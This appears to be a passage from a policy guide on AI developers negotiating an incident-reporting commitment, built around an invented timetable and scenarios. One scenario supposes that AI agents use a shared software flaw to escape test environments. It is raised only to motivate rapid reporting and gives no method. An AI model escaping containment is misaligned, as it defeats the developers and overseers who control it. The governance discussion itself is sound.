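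*Conditional promises* let developers make their own statements without first agreeing on one text. Developer A might promise to report incidents within five days whatever happens, and within three days if B and C promise the same. A then has something to carry out even if nobody follows, and B and C have a reason to promise three days too. If all three make only the conditional promise, each may wait for the others. To avoid this, they can send signed promises to a law firm, which publishes them once all have arrived.

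A promise that depends on what others do needs a specific condition. The European Union promised to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 20% by 2020, and by 30% if other developed countries made comparable efforts. It never moved to the higher target, and the meaning of "comparable" was open to dispute. In AI, OpenAI quickly matched Anthropic's offer of embedded evaluators, but neither promise was formally conditional. Developers should also keep release dates out of such conditions, because including them could breach competition law.

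### An incident-reporting commitment in fourteen weeks

In this invented case, developers A, B and C have already agreed to cooperate, unlike the three developers in the earlier payoff example. They want companies to report serious AI incidents to their home governments within 72 hours and publish a summary within 30 days. An outside auditor would check each company's incident log once a year. A, B and C hope to recruit D, a large rival, and E, a smaller company that releases open-weight models.

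The sponsors want to sign in April 2027. They decide that the duty will cover every model in use when the duty begins, so that nobody gains by releasing a model early. They do not disclose their fallback, which is to accept 120 hours if the first draft's deadline proves unworkable.

| Date in 2027 | Who sees or does what | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | A, B and C finish one page of principles, and their lawyers check it for release plans and other sensitive information | Everything |
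| 18 January | D, E, the developers' home governments and the public get the page and the full timetable | Whether to have a commitment, what it covers and who receives reports |
| 1 February | Comments on the principles close | |
| 15 February | Everyone gets the full draft at the same hour | Definitions, deadlines and audit terms |
| 1 to 12 March | D, E and any other developer that asks get private meetings of equal length | The same terms |
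| 15 March | Comments close after four weeks | |
| 5 April | The sponsors publish the revised text, with reasons for accepting or rejecting each group of comments | Errors only |
| 12 April | Deadline for pointing out errors | |
| 19 April | Signing opens to any developer | Nothing |
| 1 June | Duties begin if at least four developers have signed | |
| 1 December | Review, with one vote for each signatory | Any term |

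The governments see the principles before the sponsors choose a reporting office. If a foreign government objects to its companies sending reports to Washington or London, the sponsors can agree on a common form and let each company report in its own country. That change would be much harder if the sponsors had already chosen an office and traded other concessions for it.

E might object that it can't know about every incident because it can't tell who has downloaded its model. The sponsors could make the text more accurate by limiting E's duty to incidents it discovers or that someone reports to it. If E instead asks for an exemption for all open-weight models, the sponsors can refuse and explain that stolen or misused copies may be among the most serious cases.

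Suppose D says that 72 hours is too short because its engineers need all of that time just to establish what happened. The sponsors might do better to keep 72 hours for a first notice and allow ten days for a full account than to extend the deadline to 120 hours. D would get the time it needs, and governments would still get an early warning. A company can fairly ask for such a change without gaining the power to delay the signing.

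The timetable takes 14 weeks from the finished principles to signature. That is slow compared with the White House Accord, but the sponsors would be asking signatories to accept specific duties and an audit. The sponsors would have to spend staff time on meetings and replies, and might have to reveal how they define a serious incident before they are ready to defend the definition. No AI agreement has used this exact combination, so its benefits are untested.

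### If D opposes the commitment

Suppose D has said publicly that incident reporting will help China, and its chief executive can call the president. The sponsors should still send D the principles on 18 January, because D will see them anyway when they become public. But they should explain the plan to the president's staff on 14 January, before D can give its own account. Because the May 2026 order collapsed after last-minute calls, the sponsors should also ask for a meeting in the week of the signing.

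The sponsors can shorten the comment window on the full draft from four weeks to three and sign a week earlier, on 12 April. Cutting it further would be hard on E, which has fewer lawyers, and would save little time. D keeps its private meeting on the same terms as E. The sponsors record D's requests and accept any that improve the text, but don't postpone the signing for further talks.

The participation threshold must not require D's signature. If the threshold is any four developers, the sponsors can reach it with E or another company instead of D. If no other company will sign, D has a veto in practice, and the sponsors have to decide whether an agreement with three signatories is worth having. In the payoff example it wasn't. The sponsors could reduce the burden of reporting, perhaps by sending the summaries to other signatories and governments before publishing them, until three signatories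 would be better off with the agreement than without it.

D may publish a rival text that requires reports only after a model has caused a death. If the sponsors have already published their own definition, journalists and governments can compare the two. The sponsors might also adopt D's reporting form, so that companies can join both agreements without doing the work twice. If D leaks a clause, anyone can check it against the full draft. These steps give the sponsors less control over when the argument starts, and they won't help if D persuades the president that any reporting is harmful.

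### If the hazard is urgent

Suppose A discovers on 20 January that several companies' AI agents can use the same flaw in a common software tool to escape from test environments. If each week without shared reports carried a 2% chance of a serious attack, the total risk by 1 June would be about 31%, so the sponsors shouldn't wait for the full timetable.

The sponsors can write a one-page interim commitment on 21 January and sign it the next day. It would cover only this flaw and require companies to notify their home governments and one another within 24 hours of finding a new case. D and E would get the text before the signing, with a few hours to point out errors, and could join immediately. The sponsors would send technical details of the flaw only to people who need to fix it, but they could publish the duty to notify, the deadline and the list of signatories.

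There would be no minimum number of participants, because even two companies would benefit from warning each other. The sponsors would take comments after signing and answer them by 5 February. WTO rules similarly allow governments to take comments on urgent safety regulations after adopting them.

The interim text should expire on 1 June, when the full commitment is due to begin. Without an expiry date, A, B and C could use an emergency to impose terms that outsiders never had a chance to change. If the full commitment gets fewer than four signatures, the companies can renew the interim one, but they should have to do so publicly and invite comments again. Because it is written so quickly, the first text will probably contain mistakes. A 24-hour deadline might produce many false alarms, for example, and the companies would have to correct it within weeks.
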